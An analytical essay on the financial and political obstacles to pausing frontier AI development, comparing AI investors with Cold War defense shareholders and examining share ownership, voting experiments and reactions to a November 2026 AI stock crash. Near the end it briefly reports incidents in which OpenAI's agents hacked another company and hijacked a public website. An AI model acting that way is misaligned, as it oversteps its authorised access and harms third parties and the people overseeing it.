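Goyal and colleagues also found that weapons makers took on more debt as their growth opportunities declined. Finance theory predicts this, since a company with uncertain but promising projects has reason to avoid debt that could force it to abandon those projects. Many AI builders, however, are borrowing heavily while investors still expect rapid growth. A sudden end to that growth could therefore hurt their lenders more than the end of the Cold War hurt weapons makers' lenders.

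In November 1989, days after the Berlin Wall opened, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney raised the prospect of cutting $180 billion from Pentagon spending over three years. Shares in General Dynamics, Lockheed, Raytheon and other large contractors then fell by as much as 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Change in Europe Clouds Defense Industry Outlook* (1989). That drop understates the full loss, because investors had expected cuts for some time. The Christian Science Monitor's *Outlook Not So Bad For Big Defense Firms* reported that defense shares had already lagged the market for a year. Commoncog's *A Good Unwinding*, a business case study, says that an index of leading defense companies fell 40% within six months of the Wall's fall.

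Other investors gained from the same news. Analysts told the Los Angeles Times that government bonds rose because lower defense spending would reduce the deficit (*Dow Off 20.62 as Defense Issues Go Cold*). An AI pause would bring the government no comparable saving, since private companies pay for most AI development. The government might also collect less tax from those companies.

Event studies find a similar pattern in later conflicts. *War And Peace*, by Shapiro, Switzer and Mastroianni, found that defense shares tended to rise on news of war and fall on news of peace. During the Gulf War, companies that spent heavily on research in industries with few competitors gained most, while those with high capital expenditure gained less. But Gurdgiev, Henrichsen and Mulhair's *The budgets of wars* (2022) describes the research on what moves defense shares as largely dated and highly fragmented.

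On April 27, 2018, the leaders of North and South Korea pledged to work toward ridding the Korean Peninsula of nuclear weapons. Shen (2018) reported that the five largest American defense contractors lost about $10.2 billion in market value that day, while the S&P 500 barely moved. Lockheed Martin fell 2.5% and Northrop Grumman 3.4%. The pledge required no cut in American nuclear weapons, so if it caused the fall, investors were probably worried about weaker demand for conventional arms. On November 5, 2026, Nvidia lost more than 40 times as much market value as the five contractors had lost together.

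Arms shares seem to depend more on what governments are likely to buy than on how dangerous the world is. *The market dynamics of military conflict* (2026) compares how shares in the world's largest arms companies responded to two attacks. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the shares gained an average of 10 percentage points more than expected. The Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023 had a sharply different effect. On the SAFE Finance Blog, the researchers identify changes in government policy as an important link between a conflict and share prices.

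An arms control treaty might not cost defense investors much. A government that agrees to build fewer missiles may spend the money on submarines, or on satellites to check that the other side is complying. In 1989, the Christian Science Monitor quoted a prediction that troop cuts would be "quite good" for makers of defense electronics, because Washington would need better intelligence. A treaty that limited one weapon could leave a diversified contractor with nearly as much work as before, whereas a training pause would stop the main activity on which a frontier lab's valuation depends.

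### How General Dynamics gained by shrinking

General Dynamics stood to be among the biggest losers from the end of the Cold War. It built F-16 fighters, M-1 tanks and nuclear submarines, and defense products made up 85% of its $10.2 billion in sales in 1990. But its chairman, the former astronaut William Anders, told analysts, "I personally would like to be out of defense," according to the Los Angeles Times' *General Dynamics Plans to Cut Back Weapons Research*.

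While other contractors tried to move into civilian business, Anders sold the fighter division to Lockheed and the missile division to Hughes Aircraft. By March 1993 General Dynamics held $2.1 billion in cash, about twice what the whole company had been worth in 1991. The Los Angeles Times' *GD to Cut Corporate Staff 80%* (1993) reported that the company would pay shareholders $618 million and cut 200 of the 250 jobs at its headquarters, including Anders's own. Anders said that investors had put in the money to build up for the Cold War and should now decide for themselves where to invest it.

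General Dynamics shareholders had gained nearly $4.5 billion by 1993. Dial and Murphy (1999), in *Incentives, Downsizing, and Value Creation at General Dynamics*, calculated a return of 553% with dividends reinvested, enough to turn $1,000 into $6,530. Their later account, *Downsizing and Value Creation at General Dynamics* (2021), measures a return of more than 500% from the start of 1990. Defense shares had already begun to fall by then, so both figures may leave out earlier shareholders' losses. But someone who lost 40%, as the defense index did, and then earned 553% would still have had almost four times the original investment.

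A company can become more valuable as it shrinks if its managers stop spending money on projects that don't pay. If its cash falls at a steady rate each year, its value is

V = C/(r + d)

where C is next year's cash, r is the discount rate and d is the yearly rate of decline.

Suppose a contractor earns $200 million a year but spends $150 million of it on new weapons to keep its sales from falling. The remaining $50 million a year is worth $500 million at a 10% discount rate. If the contractor stops the spending, its earnings shrink by 10% a year, but shareholders receive the full $200 million in the first year. The company is then worth $200 million/(0.10 + 0.10), or $1 billion, which is twice its previous value even though the business will eventually disappear.

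The strategy also depended on finding buyers. Lockheed could combine the F-16 business with its own and cut duplicate costs. A McKinsey study found that 70% of the projected savings from such deals went to the sellers. But not every contractor could have sold, and General Dynamics struggled to find a buyer for its submarine yard. Tenneco, which owned the only other American submarine builder, rejected the asking price, and Anders said there was not enough work for even one yard.

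Dial and Murphy stress that companies in declining industries rarely shrink profitably. General Dynamics tied its executives' pay to shareholders' gains, which gave them a reason to sell divisions they might otherwise have fought to keep. The public was angry that executives received large bonuses while employees were losing their jobs. Shareholders' gains therefore don't show that contraction was painless, or that workers and managers elsewhere would have welcomed it.

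The success of General Dynamics supports the idea that hyperscalers could gain from lower spending, but it gives little reassurance about a company like Anthropic. If half of Anthropic's computing expenses went on training, as assumed earlier, a pause might save it about $8 billion a year, bringing its adjusted operating profit to roughly $15 billion. If this amount grew by 4% a year, the company would be worth about $270 billion at a 10% discount rate, less than a fifth of its offer price. Cash from a shrinking business could make General Dynamics' investors rich because they had paid so little for their shares, but savings could not make up for the loss of the growth that Anthropic's investors have paid for.

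### Governments wanted the bombs

Shareholders had little to do with the start of the nuclear build-up. In 1946 and 1947, officials who had assumed the United States had a stockpile of ready atomic bombs visited its weapons laboratories and were shocked to find that it did not. The government then looked for companies that could help produce more bombs, and had to persuade both AT&T and DuPont to take part. It acted mainly out of fear of the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949.

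The Soviet Union had no shareholders, yet its nuclear stockpile was larger than the American one by the end of the 1970s, so private wealth can't have been necessary for an arms race.

American law did not block an agreement either, since the 1946 Act provided that any later treaty would override any conflicting rules in the Act. Even so, Washington and Moscow did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972. The lack of large private stakes removed one obstacle to arms control, but each government still feared what would happen if it stopped and the other did not.

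An AI pause would face a similar obstacle, because governments want advanced AI for military and economic reasons. Private wealth would make a pause more difficult, but the nuclear comparison can't show how much more. This is because contractors also had some reason to resist arms control, and AI differs from nuclear weapons in many ways besides who owns it.

Governments would also need different means to pause AI. The United States could end a missile program by ordering no more missiles, since the manufacturer was not legally free to sell them to whomever it chose. Frontier labs have millions of other customers, so a government that only stopped buying AI would barely slow them down. It would have to forbid private companies from doing work that other customers would pay for.

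A government could instead take over the labs, as Congress took control of atomic energy in 1946. The government had paid for nearly all of the bomb project, so it had few private owners to compensate. Buying Anthropic at its offer price would cost $1.5 trillion, though the government could pay less if a court let it exclude expected profits. Germany's court allowed this for most of the extra years the government had promised nuclear power plants. Public ownership would remove shareholders' reason to oppose a pause, but it wouldn't guarantee one, just as government ownership of nuclear weapons plants didn't prevent the production of tens of thousands of warheads during the Cold War.

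## Whether investors' losses turn into political resistance

An AI pause would take paper wealth mainly from rich households, because they own most of the shares. These households can spend heavily on politics, although they cast few of the votes. By contrast, when the US government closed a nuclear weapons plant, taxpayers bore the loss on the buildings.

### Who owns the shares

In early 2026, the bottom half of American households by wealth held 1.1% of the shares that households own, and the next 40% held 11.6%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). The richest tenth held the remaining 87% or so. In early 2000, near the peak of the dot-com boom, the households between the bottom half and the richest tenth held 16.8%. A crash now would therefore fall more heavily on the rich than the dot-com crash did.

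The Federal Reserve also publishes dollar amounts in *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%* (2026) and in companion series for the top 0.1% and the 90th to 99th percentiles. The table uses the amounts for the third quarter of 2025 and assumes about 133 million households. Its last column applies the 27.8% fall in the S&P 500 that McCluskey forecast for a two-year pause.

| Households by wealth | Shares held, trillions of dollars | Part of the total | Average per household | Average loss in a 27.8% fall |
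|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 13.3 | 24% | $100 million | $28 million |
| Next 0.9% | 15.0 | 27% | $12.5 million | $3.5 million |
| Next 9% | 20.9 | 37% | $1.7 million | $490,000 |
| Next 40% | 6.5 | 12% | $123,000 | $34,000 |
| Bottom half | 0.6 | 1% | $9,300 | $2,600 |

Many households in the bottom half own no shares, so a typical one would lose less than the average. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* notes that the figures also include stakes in private corporations, so a family that owns a chain of car dealerships counts as a large shareholder even if it has never bought Nvidia stock.

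The Federal Reserve counts 401(k)s and similar workplace retirement accounts separately, and Americans hold these much more evenly. The richest 0.1% had 1.2% of these savings in early 2026, according to the Fed's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026), and the next 0.9% had 10.6%. The richest 1% own half of the shares but only about 12% of these retirement savings, which are partly in bonds.

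Many people save through index funds, which buy every company in an index in proportion to its market value. These savers own AI shares without having chosen them. In McCluskey's model, a saver with $100,000 in an S&P 500 fund would lose $27,800 when the pause began, about $22,000 of it from AI companies.

Foreign investors would also lose money, but they can't vote in American elections, and the Federal Reserve's accounts cover only US household wealth, so they omit foreigners' losses. Gopinath's estimate for a dot-com-sized crash implies that foreigners would bear roughly two fifths of the combined loss. They could press their own governments to stay out of an international pause, which would need South Korea's help to control the supply of chips. Share indexes in Tokyo and Seoul fell by 6% after the crash of November 5, AP reported.

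Because share ownership is so unequal, investors' losses could push politics either way. Suppose limits on data centers lower share prices by 3% and save every household $20 a month on electricity. The average household in the bottom half loses about $280 in shares and recovers it through lower bills in 14 months. The average household in the next 40% needs 15 years, and one in the top 0.1% loses $3 million. If people voted on these sums alone, about half would have a good reason to support the limits, but the other half would own almost 99% of the shares. Losses in retirement accounts would leave some more households worse off.

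A diversified investor also has a reason to favor restraint. If an AI system brought down banks or power grids, the rest of the portfolio would lose value, and avoiding that might be worth giving up some of Nvidia's growth.

### What happened when researchers gave voters shares

People who own shares differ from people who don't in income, age and much else, so comparing their votes doesn't show how owning shares affects voting. Jha and Shayo avoided this problem in *Valuing Peace* (2018; published in Econometrica in 2019) by giving financial assets to randomly chosen Israelis about six weeks before the March 2015 election.

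The researchers recruited 1,681 Jewish Israelis who had voted before. Initial surveys and screening left 1,345, of whom 1,036 were randomly assigned to receive assets and 309 to a control group. The assets were worth about $50 or $100. Some tracked Israeli shares and others Palestinian shares, while some participants received a voucher to invest. Each week participants could trade up to a tenth of their holdings, and they lost that tenth if they failed to enter a decision, which gave them a reason to follow the market. Separate anonymous surveys asked about politics. When the researchers asked participants what the study was about, only eight mentioned elections or politics.

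The main divide between left and right in Israel was over the peace process, which the left wanted to restart. Left-wing parties won 24.8% of the vote in the control group and 30.9% among those assigned assets. Right-wing parties won 35.8% and 31.2%. Jha and Shayo had recruited extra centrists, who change sides more easily. With the sample reweighted to match the Jewish electorate, the left gained 4.3 percentage points and the right lost 5.1, with standard errors of 2 to 3 points. The effect on voting intentions was still there a year later.

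Peace talks tend to raise share prices in the region, so participants who still held assets on election day had a financial reason to support talks. About a third of those assigned assets had to cash out before then, and their votes moved at least as much, even though they no longer had investments to protect. Assets worth $50 also changed votes about as much as assets worth $100. Jha and Shayo conclude that following the market made people more aware of what the conflict was costing the economy.

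They also compared participants whose assets had gained value with those whose assets had lost it. In the table, a move of one bloc to the left, such as from right to center, counts as 0.5, so a figure of 0.05 means about one person in ten moved one bloc.

| Average shift to the left | Cashed out before the election | Still invested on election day |
|---|---|---|
| Asset had risen | 0.067 | 0.055 |
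| Asset had fallen | 0.084 | 0.005 |

People who had sold at a loss changed their votes, but people with losses on paper hardly did. Jha and Shayo suggest that a realized loss makes people warier of risk, though they call this part of the analysis exploratory, and the groups are small. If the pattern held for AI shares, a lower balance in a 401(k) might not change many votes until the owner had to sell. Even then, a voter who had become warier of risk might turn against AI instead of against the pause.

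The experiment can't show whether shareholders would oppose a pause. Investors in Israel could expect peace to raise share prices as well as make them safer, whereas a pause would lower the price of Nvidia's shares for the sake of safety. The participants also had to think about their investments every week, which many owners of index funds never do. We also can't infer how a founder with billions would lobby from the behavior of people with $100 of shares.

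Another experiment measured views on regulation more directly. In *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences*, Margalit and Shayo studied 2,700 adults in England and gave 1,560 of them money to invest over six weeks. Each received £50, according to VoxEU's *How financial markets shape social values and political views*. Those who traded real shares moved to the right on inequality and redistribution by 11% to 14% of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters. They also moved to the right on the regulation and taxation of markets. Trading with pretend money had no detectable effect, and it made little difference whether people's investments did well.

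In both experiments, owning shares seems to have affected what people noticed and whom they trusted more than it led them to vote to benefit their own portfolios. A boom in AI share trading might therefore make the public warier of regulation even if nobody lost money. The English participants' move to the right is the more relevant result, since a pause is a form of regulation, but neither experiment included a question about a rule that would directly cut the value of participants' own shares.

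### How politicians reacted to the November sell-off

President Trump quickly tried to make the losses a political issue. On November 5 he wrote that the market had crashed "because the Dumocrats had a big Tuesday" (Mollman 2026, *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers*). In another post he told Americans that their 401(k)s had fallen because of the election. The next day he said he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence."

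Trump had already rejected a slowdown in September for fear of losing ground to China, so the crash didn't turn him against restraint. He softened his tone on data centers in response to local opposition. In August he warned that places that refused them risked becoming "backwards and poor," but in October he suggested that companies could pay residents a "dividend."

Blaming Democrats for the crash works only if voters believe they caused it. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, call that claim "a curious rewriting of history," since AI shares had fallen sharply before the election. They cite an October estimate by the research firm Gartner that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. Some of the lost wealth would then result from overspending, though voters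 can't tell how much from their account balances.

Two days before the crash, voters backed restrictions in 40 of 41 data center ballot measures across ten states. At least 17 of the measures were outright bans on large data centers. In an NBC exit poll cited in *The Great AI Trade + Blue Wave Mash-Up* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026), 56% of voters called data centers a major or crucial factor in their choice. Democrats also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after promising to pause or slow construction. Those states have more than 40% of planned American data center capacity, according to an estimate in *The Blue Wave & AI Data Centers, a Glass Half Full* (Parekh, 2026).

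The prospect of lower share prices didn't stop voters from restricting data centers, but many may never have considered it. The measures were also local and didn't cover AI training. A town that bans a data center avoids the noise and the strain on its water supply, while shareholders all over the world split the loss, so investors probably have less influence over such votes than over a national law.

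Mollman also reports that members of Congress who supported data centers were more likely to lose their seats. But Republicans supported data centers more than Democrats did, and 2026 was a bad year for Republicans whatever they thought of data centers.

A University of Michigan survey published on November 6, the morning after the crash, found that consumer sentiment had risen among Americans with low and moderate wealth but fallen among those with the largest stock portfolios, as the ownership figures would suggest. Most people had probably answered before the crash, so their answers more likely reflect the decline in AI shares during October. People who feel gloomy about the economy also don't necessarily oppose a pause.

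Officials' statements after November 5 are better evidence of whether losses change policy. Texas Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa kept her plan to pause new data centers. The day after the crash, KFYI's *Hinojosa Seeks Halt On New Texas Data Centers* (2026) reported that the pause would last until the legislature met in January. On November 11, EconoTimes' *Texas Gov.-Elect Hinojosa Seeks Pause on New Data Center Construction* (2026) reported that it would last until lawmakers set rules. The second version matches her campaign platform and would mean a much longer pause, since she doesn't take office until January.

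In the week after the crash, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called for a moratorium on data centers and urged his party to act before it lost its Senate majority. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) describes this as a response to Republican election losses. Sanders wrote that Democrats "must deliver" a moratorium. On November 17, a group of House Democrats and members-elect urged Congress to pass the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). The group included Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which helps decide how bills reach the House floor.

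These politicians already favored limits. McGovern was an original cosponsor of the moratorium bill, and Hawley had long criticized data centers. Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI the day before the crash, so her statement isn't evidence of how the losses affected her. Financial losses would be more likely to sway party leaders and undecided members, who can let a bill die without explaining why. Lindblom's theory predicts this kind of quiet retreat, which is very hard to observe.

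Some lawmakers may settle for a law milder than a moratorium. Newsweek describes a bill from Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, that would have made technology companies pay for the power and infrastructure their data centers need. The Senate blocked it, but Trump had said he would sign it. Matt Hasan, an economist who thinks a national moratorium would be too costly, told Newsweek that a coalition demanding accountability is not the same as one "prepared to halt construction nationally." A law that made data centers more expensive would cost shareholders less than a moratorium and would address voters' complaints about their utility bills.

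The November crash was also a mild test because it was short and uneven. The analyst Dan Ives called the sell-off a buying opportunity, and the S&P 500 recovered most of its loss within a week. Baker (2026) reported in *The beginning of the end of the AI bubble?* that CoreWeave fell 15.4% over election week, while Alphabet gained 2.1%. When Newsweek asked the Data Center Coalition about the election, the industry trade group stressed jobs and local tax revenue and promised to work with communities. Losses that lasted a year and hit most retirement accounts might produce a much angrier response.

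### Executives and employees who ask for restraint

Some people who own AI shares, or expect to, have asked for limits on their own industry. On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed, although all three run companies whose value depends on growth.

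Signing a letter costs an employee very little. Suppose an engineer owns $2 million of shares that would lose 69% in a pause, the loss for frontier labs in McCluskey's model. If one signature raises the chance of a pause by one in a million, the engineer's expected loss is $1.38. If a chief executive owns $10 billion of the same shares and publicly calling for a pause raises its chance by one percentage point, the expected loss is $69 million. The employees' letter shows that shareholders can favor restraint, but not that they would accept a large loss for it. The executives' statements are harder to explain if the executives care only about share prices and expect a slowdown to lower them.

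AI executives may be afraid of what they are building. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), an article from The Conversation, cites recent incidents in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company and hijacked a public website. A lab that slowed down alone would lose customers to its rivals, so an executive who feared a disaster would sensibly ask for rules that bound every lab. Amodei's plan began with independent safety reviewers inside the labs, then common standards among democratic countries, and eventually a global agreement.

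The same article suggests that limits could serve the leading labs' interests. A voluntary slowdown might head off the Sanders bill. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller competitors from catching up, especially Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The labs could also concentrate on making a profit after years of heavy spending. If their models stopped improving, safety would be a convenient explanation.

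A desire to head off the Sanders bill can't explain all of this support. Anthropic said in June that the world should be able to pause AI, and the employees published their letter in July, but Sanders and Casar didn't announce their bill until September. The companies could still have expected tougher regulation, since Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez had introduced their data center bill in March.

Export limits are ambiguous evidence because they would hurt Chinese rivals but could also support a pause, which a country that refused to join could undermine if it had unlimited access to chips. Safety standards are easier to interpret, because their effect on competition depends on their design. If every developer had to spend $1 billion a year on safety tests, Anthropic would pay about 1.5% of its revenue at its third-quarter pace, while a developer with $2 billion in revenue would pay half of its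 revenue. A cap on the capability of new models would instead restrict the leading labs first, and smaller companies could catch up to the cap.

| Evidence to look for | If executives mainly fear the risk | If they mainly want to protect their lead |
|---|---|---|
| Which rules they support | Caps that restrict the most capable models first | Costly requirements that small companies struggle to meet |
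| Their position if their company falls behind | Unchanged | Less support for rules that would keep it behind |
| Private lobbying | Matches their public statements | Seeks exemptions or weaker enforcement |
| Acting before rivals do | Accept a serious loss of sales | Take only cheap steps |

So far the evidence is mixed. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to admit independent reviewers, which burdens them far less than delaying a model would. Anthropic later postponed training its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for its rivals, but a delay that short would cost the company only about 1% of its value. Amodei still opposes a general pause, perhaps because it would hurt Anthropic or because he thinks governments couldn't enforce it.

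Many executives probably want both to protect their companies' lead and to prevent a disaster. Which motive is stronger would matter if Congress considered a strict law. Executives who mainly wanted to protect their lead would support reviewers and export limits but fight a long pause, while those who feared a disaster might accept a pause if it applied to everyone. Once OpenAI's shares are trading, investors' reactions could help tell these motives apart. If a proposed rule lowered the expected value of the leading labs and their executives kept supporting it, protecting that value would probably not be their reason.
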